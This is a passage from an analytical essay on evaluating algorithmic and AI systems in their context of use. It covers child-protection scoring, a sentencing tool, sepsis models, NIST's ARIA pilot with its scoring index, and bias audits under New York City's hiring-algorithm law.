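In the clinics and at Duke, staff mostly tried to get a system's results to the people who needed them, but staff can also improve on a system by disagreeing with it. Since 2016, child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. The tool gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. In its first version, the score combined predictions of whether someone would report the child again and whether the authorities would place the child in foster care.

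In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. They repeated the analysis after the county sent them corrected data. The table shows the share of children investigated in each case.

| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
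|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Workers with the score, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Score alone, corrected data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the score, corrected data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The researchers also watched and interviewed workers, who said they considered everything they knew about a family and allowed for the tool's limitations. An auditor who examined only the scores would have reported a gap of about 18 points, but the gap in the county's decisions was about 7 points.

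The result depends partly on the hypothetical rule, which would have led to more investigations than the workers ordered. A stricter rule, limited to children the tool placed in its highest-risk group, would have covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That 11.7-point gap is still larger than the workers' gap, even though the rule would have produced far fewer investigations. A gap in investigations isn't necessarily unfair, though, since children in one group may be at greater risk.

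The corrected data reversed another finding. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, had first found the score alone 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, and now found it 2 points less accurate. They concluded that they could not tell which was better. They also objected to the comparison because it judged workers on how well they predicted the outcomes the tool predicts, "a game they are not actually playing".

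Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with the score alone "purely theoretical" because the county never intended to use the tool without people. They used records from 2010 to 2020 to compare decisions before and after the tool was introduced. They estimate that it reduced the 11-point racial gap in investigations by 3.3 points. Most of the reduction came from high-risk reports, many of which the county investigated unless a supervisor objected. Two of the three authors helped to develop the tool, which is a reason to look for independent confirmation.

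These findings are compatible, because the workers may have reduced the inequality in the tool's recommendations even as the tool made their own decisions less unequal than before. Workers also seem to have noticed some of the tool's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault produced some wrong scores, and found that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong.

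A randomised trial gives the strongest evidence that people can get more from a score by using it selectively. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 cases in a county where teams of about five people decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a score that predicted removal into foster care, and they did so in at least 73% of those decisions. Those children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the control group, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups.

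The teams did not achieve this by investigating more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills conclude from the teams' written notes that the score drew attention to other information, such as a recent change in a family's circumstances. They suggest that workers were looking for children whom an investigation would help, who are not always the children at highest risk. If so, an evaluator who judged the tool by how often workers followed it would have missed most of its value.

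Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. That estimate is less certain than the main result, because legal and practical obstacles ruled out a trial in which the algorithm made the decisions. Their trial also covered only one county and was part of a research programme co-led by the tool's main developer. But the researchers registered the trial in advance and measured injuries using hospital records, which the child-protection workers did not control.

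### A sentencing tool that judges ignored

Pennsylvania introduced its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020 to help judges find offenders who might suit an alternative sentence. It uses details such as age and previous convictions to estimate the risk of a new conviction. If the risk is low or high, the words "Additional Information" appear on a form as a suggestion that the judge order a report on the defendant.

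For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people in the state's courts and related agencies, including 15 judges. Only two judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. Several did not know where on the form to look. One did not believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

Distrust of algorithms was only part of the reason, since some judges were enthusiastic about other risk assessments. Pruss puts more weight on how the courts and the state's sentencing commission worked. Judges had settled habits about ordering reports, and in many counties the reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. The commission had also removed the risk score from the form after public criticism, so judges saw less information. The pandemic disrupted the six months of training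 the commission had planned.

Pruss approached 86 judges and only 17% took part. The sample probably over-represents judges who were interested in such tools, which makes their neglect of this tool more striking. Some judges declined because they knew nothing about the tool. The commission's figures show that judges did not order reports at a different rate after the tool was introduced, which supports her account.

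In 2019, before the launch, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University audited the tool's accuracy and fairness. They projected that counties would become more consistent in ordering reports, but they assumed that every judge would follow the tool, which did not happen. Because non-use prevents harm as well as benefit, critics who feared that the tool would worsen racial bias could reasonably see the judges' indifference as good news.

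### Factory workers as evaluators

People who do a job often know in advance where a new tool will cause trouble. In *It Doesn’t Know Anything About my Work*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2025) had factory workers help evaluate an AI assistant for manufacturing, an approach they call "participatory benchmarking". They report that the workers' knowledge of their jobs allowed a more detailed assessment of how well it worked and helped the developers improve the assistant. This finding is about the evaluation and doesn't establish that the assistant made anyone's work better.

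A project at the toy maker LEGO had a similar limit. According to *Participatory AI* (2025), quality-control workers helped design an AI system that guides them in measuring parts. They change jobs often and have little time to learn each task. Their objections helped shape the interface and how the problem was defined, but researchers alone chose the AI methods, and nobody checked how the system performed over time. Asking workers is a good way to find mismatches between a tool and a job, but someone still has to check how well the tool works in use.

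### Have better models closed the gap?

An engineer might answer that most of these cases involve weak models or careless deployment. On this view, Epic sold a poor model, the Thai clinics needed better lighting, and Pennsylvania should have trained its judges.

Epic's second sepsis model, released in 2022, is a good test of the first complaint. The original could use antibiotics as an input, so its score might reflect that a doctor had already started treatment. Epic addressed this and other criticisms in the new model, and let each hospital adjust it using the hospital's own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four American health systems.

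The new model did better than the old one at every site and on every measure. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic, the developer, had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, so this time its figures were close to what outsiders found. The new model's results still differed between sites, as the table shows.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
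| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

A hospital that copied another's alert threshold could get very different results. At Emory, a threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share.

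The last row reflects differences in how quickly hospitals can get a blood count, which the model needs to give a reliable score in a patient's first hour. The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis during that hour and had no blood count. Counting them as missed lowers it to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. As in the Thai clinics, the model depends on inputs that some workplaces can't supply in time.

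The model did worse at the two specialist centres, where patients had more complex illnesses and more of the sepsis began after admission. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. Their study was not designed to show whether the model saved lives.

The engineer is therefore right that a better model can remove much of the problem. The new version did better at all four sites, which also suggests that a ranking of two models may carry over between sites more reliably than their scores. But the new version did not perform equally well everywhere, and accuracy was not always the main obstacle, since a more accurate prediction would have made no difference to a judge who never looked at it.

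Anyone who blames failures on careless introduction partly concedes the sociotechnical argument. If the same model succeeds where staff introduce it well and fails where they do not, then whether it works depends on more than the model. The engineer can still sensibly assess the model and its introduction separately to decide what to repair or whom to blame. But a hospital deciding whether to switch on the alerts needs to know what will happen when its own staff receive them. Careless introduction also does not explain the child-protection trial, in which workers did well by using the score selectively.

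### How common is this?

Case studies can show that the place of use sometimes changes a system's results, which is enough to support the first step of the argument, but not how often this happens or how large the change usually is. Researchers study organisations that let them in, and these may be better run than most. Cheng and colleagues praised Allegheny County for its openness and noted that many agencies are much more guarded. But a striking failure is more likely to attract researchers and reporters than a tool that works as intended. These biases skew the evidence in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is stronger.

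Repeated tests of one product give better evidence of whether the place of use matters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external studies of Epic's first sepsis model found AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. But the hospitals in those studies were not a random sample. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second model, and the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied all had researchers able to test it. A hospital without such staff may have more trouble adjusting the model or noticing that it performs badly.

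How often a model works differently from one hospital to another matters for assurance, because local testing takes time and money. If a model behaved almost identically in 95 hospitals out of 100, a buyer might reasonably rely on other hospitals' results and watch for problems. Researchers could estimate this frequency by taking the same measurements at a random sample of hospitals already using the model.

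## Building the context of use into a test

Testing a system separately in every hospital, office or factory that might use it costs more than many organisations can afford. It would be cheaper to build typical conditions of use into one shared test. NIST tried this in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme and reported on the pilot in November 2025.

In *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) proposed to study "the combined system of models and people", as a sociotechnical researcher would. They argued that people use language models in so many ways that scoring answers against ground truth cannot measure accuracy or reveal harm. This claim is too strong, because their plan asked assessors to judge whether travel information was true, which requires a right answer. But the accuracy of a bus timetable doesn't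 show what a traveller will do with it, and they wanted the pilot to study that as well.

### Three tasks and three kinds of test

According to the pilot report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), five organisations submitted seven applications. These were text chatbots built on language models. Each took on one or more of three everyday tasks, which stood in for more serious risks:

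- *TV Spoilers.* The application discusses a television series without giving away what happens after a chosen episode. This stands in for keeping dangerous information, for instance about biological materials, from people who might misuse it.
- *Meal Planner.* The application adapts recipes to the user's diet, allergies and tastes. This stands in for the risk that an AI system serves some groups of people worse than others.
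- *Pathfinder.* The application plans a trip. This stands in for the risk that an AI system confidently states falsehoods.

NIST tested applications at three levels. In model testing, a script sent a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, or "guardrails". In field testing, people used it as they might in ordinary life. An application violated a guardrail if it released forbidden information or withheld permitted information, so a TV application could not pass by refusing to discuss television.

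### One meal planner, from conversation to score

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST turned the conversations into a score and gives results for three applications. Application C was a meal planner built on an open-source model.

NIST (2025) lists the eight prompts in its Meal Planner script, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. They include requests for a vegetarian version and for versions suited to a coeliac patient and someone with a nut allergy. Field testers instead planned a meal to suit their own diet or preferences, and could send as many messages as they liked. Red teamers tried to get recipes with prohibited ingredients, or to make the application withhold information it should have given.

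Annotators then read the conversations and answered set questions, such as whether the application had worked as claimed. Across the pilot, seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations. They chose "unable to determine" in 111 of their 741 answers to the question about guardrail violations. Red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires. Field testers, for example, rated how helpful the information was on a seven-point scale and said how likely they were to cook the meal.

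NIST combined the answers in its Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, with higher numbers for greater risk. It calculated Application C's score as follows:

1. *Questions.* For the scripted conversations, the annotators' answers produced scores of 9.00 for not working as claimed, 7.00 for responses that did not reflect the query, 5.33 for guardrail violations, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 for user dissatisfaction.
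2. *Model testing.* The mean of those five scores is 6.30.
3. *Field testing.* The annotators' scores averaged 3.56, and the median of the five scores from the testers' questionnaire was 2.03. The mean of 3.56 and 2.03 is 2.80.
4. *Red teaming.* The annotators' scores averaged 3.74 and the red teamers' own scores 3.05, which gives 3.39.
5. *Overall.* The index takes the highest score from the three levels, so Application C scored 6.30.

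Taking the highest score prevents a bad result from being averaged out, which is sensible in a measure of risk. But the least reliable level can then determine the overall score. Greenberg and colleagues point out that Application C's high scores in model testing came from small samples. If NIST had averaged the three levels, the application would have scored 4.16.

### Where the levels disagreed

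| | Travel planner (Application A) | TV guide (Application B) | Meal planner (Application C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each describes a different application doing a different task. Each level of testing produced the worst result in one column. Compared with field testing, model testing made the travel planner look less risky and the meal planner look more risky. On these figures, adding a fixed amount to a model-testing score would not predict the field result.

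Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or the script may have been unlike real meal planning. Missed problems were probably not the main cause, because the annotators also found far fewer problems in the field testers' conversations than in the scripted ones. They answered the same five questions at all three levels, and their scores average 6.30 for model testing, 3.41 for red teaming and 2.84 for field testing.

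Field testers, who used the TV guide, and annotators, who read the transcripts, judged it differently. The testers typically gave it middling ratings for helpfulness and completeness and strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers, but the annotators recorded some guardrail violations. The application may have withheld too much, which counts as a violation and would also frustrate users. Or some testers may not have recognised a spoiler, since people who have not seen a series may not know what gives the plot away.

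The TV guide's score also depended on how NIST summarised the questionnaire answers. NIST used the mean for the red teamers' answers but the median for the field testers', which was 5.00. If it had used the mean for both, the field testers' figure would have been 3.33 and field testing would have scored 3.46. Red teaming would then have been the worst level, and the overall score would have fallen from 4.29 to 3.55. NIST says many ways of summarising are possible, and it plans to explore weighting some questions more than others.

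NIST acknowledges further limits. The index has no measure of uncertainty, so readers cannot tell which differences in scores are larger than chance would produce, and NIST does not allow anyone to rank models with it. The pilot scored only risks to validity and reliability, and NIST decided which questions were relevant to those risks only after the testing. It also had not formally validated the index.

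The field-testing scores for low-value information also look odd. The three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42, although they were doing different tasks. Greenberg and colleagues list superfluous content among the recurring risks, but the similar scores may reflect the small amount of data more than the applications, since annotators made only 65 annotations in that category during the whole pilot.

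In September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, a guide to planning an ARIA-style evaluation for any AI application. The manual outlines the components of such an evaluation, whereas the 2025 report described how NIST tested seven applications. The manual makes the procedure easier to repeat, but repeating it will not show whether the index measures what it should.

### Starting from a particular workplace

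NIST chose ARIA's tasks and questions itself. Two methods published in 2026 start instead with people who know a particular workplace or industry.

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a way to turn people's concerns about a system into constructs, which are defined things to measure. A team interviews the people who will choose, use or be affected by the system, and reads the organisation's documents. It groups the concerns into constructs, works out how the system could cause each outcome, and lists the evidence that would reveal that outcome. The resulting "Context Brief" separates questions that can be answered with a computer test from those that require observing people at work.

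Their example is an imaginary publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees. It wants software to rank applicants for a safety-critical job controlling rail operations, and a chatbot that recruiters can ask about the candidates. One concern is that staff might rely on the tool too much and lose their own skills. The team calls this "over-reliance" and suggests it might happen if recruiters who are short of time accept the top-ranked candidates by default. The evidence to collect includes facts about the recruiters that a benchmark could not measure, such as how often they override the ranking and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application itself.

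The example leaves out the hardest part, which is working out whether recruiters who rarely override a ranking are relying on it too much or the ranking is good. An evaluator has to know what recruiters do when the ranking is wrong. Researchers learned this about child-protection workers when a fault gave the workers incorrect scores. The sample brief also lists recruiters and managers as stakeholders but omits the applicants, although Holmes and colleagues include them elsewhere among the people affected. An employer could easily make the same omission, and the evaluation would then measure only what worries the employer. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that an invented case cannot show how well the method works when there are office politics, poor records or a lack of skilled staff.

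The other method builds test scenarios from real uses of AI. For *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) asked 17 experts from the American financial sector about their most important uses of AI. The experts described six, including supporting call-centre staff and gathering evidence of financial crime. For each use, a worksheet recorded the sector, users, intended outcomes, expected benefits and harms, and measures of success.

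The researchers then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to expand the six uses into 107 scenarios. One scenario for financial crime, for example, was about monitoring cryptocurrency transactions. For each scenario, the model first wrote a title and a one-sentence description, then added users, benefits, risks and measures, and finally wrote a short story and an objective for red teamers. Two researchers checked its work at every stage.

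The six uses came from people who know the industry, but much of the detail in the scenarios came from a language model. A scenario written this way can be plausible but fail to reflect which steps the staff at a particular bank skip when they are busy. The researchers had a checklist for deciding whether a scenario was ready to use, but had not formally tested it with experts. They also note that banks often never learn whether a report of suspicious activity helped the police, so even a realistic scenario may not show whether the tool is useful in the long run.

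### Two meanings of context

Both methods and ARIA treat context as a list of conditions that somebody can write down before the test. NIST takes its definition of context from a usability standard, which lists users, goals, tasks, resources and several kinds of environment. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Kumar, 2026) goes further by setting out the subject matter and the testing procedure in two ontologies, formal descriptions of the things in a domain and how they relate. This is meant to make tests easier to reproduce.

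Marres and Sormani contrast such lists with a "situation", which people produce as they interact. Sormani borrows a distinction from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel between "standing" contingencies, which come with a practice, and those that arise as people carry it out. For example, a planner can list a bus's route and number of seats in advance. But Sormani also describes a self-driving shuttle that stopped abruptly while a passenger was praising how it got through narrow places. The operator remarked that it stopped like this every time. A list could include "unexplained stops", but it would not show how the people on board made sense of one, which might affect whether they took the shuttle again.

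The script for the meal planner shows why this matters for a test, because its messages don't respond to what the application says. In the last message, the imaginary user says, "I was expecting some cheese in the ingredients." NIST wrote this before the application had produced any recipe. A person would normally say it only after reading a recipe without cheese, but the script sends it even if the recipe includes cheese. Other scripted messages begin with "Ok, thanks" or "Actually, this is what I meant", regardless of the application's last reply.

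Field testing avoided this problem because the testers could react to each reply and decide when they had what they needed. ARIA therefore covers some of what Marres and Sormani mean by a situation, at least within the chat window. It leaves out what happens beyond the chat, such as the cooking and how the meal suits the other people who eat it.

People who prefer lists are right that evaluators have to write something down, or nobody could repeat the test. But a test can set the task and leave the conversation open, as ARIA's field tests did. Evaluators can then study the records for conditions they had not thought of and add them to the next test. Their list would improve with use, though it would still be incomplete.

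### Another laboratory

Critics can object that ARIA's standardised context replaces one artificial test with a more elaborate one. NIST set the tasks, the testers worked in what Schwartz and colleagues call "quasi-real world conditions", and nobody was relying on the results for an actual meal or holiday. On this view, someone still has to judge whether the test resembles the intended use.

Using everyday tasks, such as trying to get a system to reveal how *Friends* ends, as stand-ins for serious risks adds another projection. Schwartz and colleagues say the stand-ins remove the dangerous content but keep the way people try to get it. They are reasonable for studying how people phrase requests or try to get round a refusal, but they are a poor guide to whether a system will protect information about biological weapons, since developers may build those safeguards separately and with much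 more care. Someone who wants a weapon may also try harder than a test volunteer.

Choong and colleagues give the main reason for standardising anyway, which is that people need to compare systems, especially when making large purchases. If three companies offer a bank a call-centre assistant, and each reports results from its own test, the bank can't tell whether the best score reflects the best assistant or the easiest test. A shared laboratory test is still useful when it reproduces the conditions that matter. Choong and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how similar two scenarios must be for a fair comparison.

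For a purchase, though, the bank can write a scenario from its own calls and test all three assistants on it. The results will be comparable with one another and relevant to that bank, but another bank could rely on them only if its calls were similar. A regulator comparing products across an industry needs a shared scenario, and has to accept that it will fit any one workplace less closely.

NIST is developing both general and context-specific tests. In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched AI Technology Evaluation, which tests models on hidden data with common measures and scoring. The following month it released TEVV-Athlon, a draft four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI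 Is Evaluated* that the agency values both approaches. ARIA is meant to combine them, but its pilot does not yet offer the main benefit of standardisation, which is being able to compare systems. The pilot had seven applications and only three tasks, so some applications must have shared a task, but NIST could not rank even those because it lacked a measure of uncertainty.

ARIA's results give the sociotechnical argument some support. Annotators asked the same five questions about the same meal planner, but their scores differed greatly depending on whether a script or a person had been talking to it. Defenders of model-level tests can accept this result and attribute the difference to the script, and the script's remark about cheese makes that explanation plausible. The samples were also small, so the difference could be due to chance.

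The pilot provides less evidence about whether a system works in a particular place, because nobody used the applications at work. It also had no comparison group, such as people planning a meal with a cookbook, so it cannot show whether the applications helped anyone. The evidence from the Thai clinics and the American hospitals is much better on that point. ARIA could add to that evidence if researchers tested an application with a script and with field testers, then followed it into real use to see which test better predicted the results.

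NIST does not present ARIA as assurance. GovCIO Media & Research reports that ARIA is not a certification programme, and the pilot's rules barred participants from advertising that they had taken part or from making claims about how their applications performed.

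## What an audit certifies: New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Unlike NIST's pilot, New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish audit results for software that helps them choose among job applicants. The law, in force since 2023, was the first anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. According to the third step of the sociotechnical argument, assurance is a statement about use on which others rely. The New York law makes it possible to compare what the audits establish with what people think they establish.

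### Comfort without knowledge

The accounting scholar Michael Power gave the best-known sceptical account of auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997), written about Britain after auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. An auditor can't easily observe whether a university teaches well, but can check whether it has a system for reviewing its teaching. Universities and other organisations therefore wrote procedures, kept records and set targets that an auditor could inspect. Power argued that organisations reshape themselves in this way to become auditable, and that an audit can then reassure the public without anyone learning much about the quality of the teaching.

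Critics mainly object that Power generalised from too little evidence. The book applies the word "audit" to very different kinds of checking, and it doesn't measure how often audits reassure people without informing them. Some audits uncover fraud or waste, and a record that staff first kept for the auditor may later improve their work. Power's argument therefore has to be checked case by case. New York is a useful case because researchers have counted the audits, read them and interviewed the people who carry them out.

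### Which tools count, who audits and what employers publish

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to "automated employment decision tools". These are programs, based on machine learning or similar techniques, that score, classify or recommend candidates and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under rules that the city adopted in 2023, an employer has to work through five steps:

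1. *Decide whether the tool counts.* It does if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Choosing whom to interview counts as well as the final decision to hire.
2. *Find an independent auditor.* Anyone who helped to develop, sell or use the tool is excluded, and so is anyone with a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.
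3. *Supply data.* The auditor normally uses records of real candidates, which may come from several employers. If there are too few records, the auditor can use "test data" instead. The city set no requirements for test data, except that the auditor must explain where they came from.
4. *Have the auditor compare groups.* The comparison covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these.
5. *Publish a summary.* The employer posts the results for each group on its website, along with the number of candidates whose sex or race is unknown. It also has to tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use such a tool.

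Local Law 144 requires the employer to get a new audit every year but not to act on the results, although other laws still forbid discrimination. The law sets no minimum result, so its "bias audit" lacks the standard an audit needs and is closer to an evaluation that somebody else has to interpret.

### Calculating an impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

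Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply to a firm, and its hiring tool selects 120 of the men and 75 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 30% for men and 25% for women, so the impact ratio for women is 25 ÷ 30, or 0.83. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and warrants a closer look. If the tool had selected 70 women instead of 75, the ratio would have been 0.78, which is below that threshold.

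For tools that score candidates without selecting any, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all candidates. The city's rules give the example of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median, which gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. An employer that published this result could keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

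Some of the groups in the example are very small. There are only 12 Asian women, so one more high score would raise their ratio from 0.33 to 0.44. The baseline is the group with the highest rate, however small. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate. If the fourth had too, every other group's ratio would have dropped by about a quarter.

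### What the ratio leaves out

An employer that chose interviewees at random would get ratios close to 1.00, as long as enough people applied. The ratio therefore can't show whether a tool predicts who will do the job well, and the law doesn't require evidence that it does. The auditor of the culture-fit tool would not have to find out what "culture fit" means or whether people with high scores make better colleagues.

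The ratio also may not reflect how recruiters use a score. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each group score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores, and 15 of them are men, then 5% of the women and 15% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.33. An auditor could easily calculate this second ratio, but only after learning the employer's cutoff.

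Tools that select candidates can present the opposite difficulty. The rules give the example of counting applicants who reach an interview "after use of" a tool, but recruiters may have helped choose those applicants. A good impact ratio could then mean that the tool selects evenly across groups, or that recruiters corrected its disparities, as child-protection workers did with a different tool in Allegheny County.

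The required calculation omits disability, as well as age and pregnancy. A timed test might exclude people who type slowly because of an impairment, and the published table would not show it. Adding a row for disability would help only a little, because many applicants do not disclose a disability and a single rate would combine people whom the test affects in different ways. An auditor would probably learn more by asking some disabled people to take the test. The employer's notice must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, but Local Law 144 does not require the employer to offer another way to apply.

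### How many employers published an audit

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024).

Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can tell how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit broke the law. Such an employer might not use a hiring algorithm, or might have decided that its tool doesn't count. It might also be ignoring the law, or have an audit that it prefers not to publish. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using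 these tools for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether this made its hiring fairer, because nobody has to measure the bias of the people who now make those decisions.

Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so the results may differ for shop or warehouse work. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants. Still, they had training and a list of things to look for, and they often clicked through 17 or more pages without success. An ordinary job seeker is unlikely to do better. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help a person decide whether to apply.

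### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find for *Auditing the Audits*. By November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports, counting each combination of tool and job as a separate audit.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that nearly all the ratios in 13 earlier reports were above 0.8. The findings differ less than they appear to, because each audit contains many ratios (the city's culture-fit example has 23) and a single low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%.

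Many of the figures were hard to interpret, for several reasons:

- *Invented scores.* Test data appeared in 16% of the reports. In at least one audit, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such scores will tend to produce ratios near 1.00 whatever the real tool does.
- *Pooled records.* Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Some employers' reports contained what seemed to be the same results.
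- *Unnamed jobs.* In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify the job for which the employer used the tool.
- *Unknown candidates.* In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some candidates was missing, and in several this was true of most candidates.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the unknown candidates could change an audit's results. Suppose another 100 people applied to the imaginary firm without stating their sex. If all were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 75 out of 400, or 18.75%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 175 out of 400, or 43.75%. If the men's rate stayed at 30%, the ratio for women could be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.46. When the researchers applied this method to the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unknown candidates are unlikely to all belong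 to one group. When they assumed instead that these candidates resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

News outlets, vendors and auditors nevertheless presented the audits as much more than tables of rates. News outlets reported that employers would have to show that their software was "free from racial and gender bias". One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of candidates. This supports the third step of the argument, because the vendor and the auditor turned a calculation of past selection rates into a claim about a tool that others could rely on.

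### What the auditors said

Between July and December 2023, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts working with the law (*Auditing Work*, 2024). They had invited 42, and some firms with published audits declined, so the sample may lean towards people with complaints. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but did not think it created an effective auditing system.

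Auditors commonly had difficulty getting data. The law binds employers, but the vendors that supply the tools often hold the records, and one auditor said they had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to obtain them. The same auditor said that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that gave "stellar results". Another auditor's client had no records of gender, so it assumed that half its candidates were women because half the population is, although the city forbids employers to fill such gaps by guessing.

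The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor should do. Some only calculated the ratios, while others prepared clients for an audit, advised them on how to improve, or certified that somebody else had done an audit properly. Two said this other work paid better than the audits. An auditor who hopes to sell a client more services has a reason to stay on good terms with it. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit. But one interviewee argued that working closely with clients improved their records, which made better audits possible.

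The firms that help employers become "audit ready" fit Power's account of auditing. Software is now taking over part of this work. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe how their company adapted its broader bias-auditing method to the requirements of Local Law 144, then automated the adapted version.

In other respects New York fits Power's thesis badly. Some clients learned uncomfortable things from their audits, and one auditor compared their reactions to the stages of grief, from insisting that they must have sent the wrong data to accepting the result. Any comfort the audits gave probably went to employers and vendors, since job seekers hardly ever saw them. Many employers in New York also seem to have concluded that they did not need an audit, whereas the organisations Power described remade themselves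 to pass one.

### Enforcement from 2023 to 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts separately. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. They note that a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and that publishing a ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring one. An employer with a bad result may therefore find it cheaper to hide the audit and risk the fine. Several auditors told the interviewers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. If these accounts are accurate, the published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

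The risk of a fine was small. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" that December, citing its handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the department had found one. These may not all be violations, because it is hard to tell from outside whether the law covers a company.

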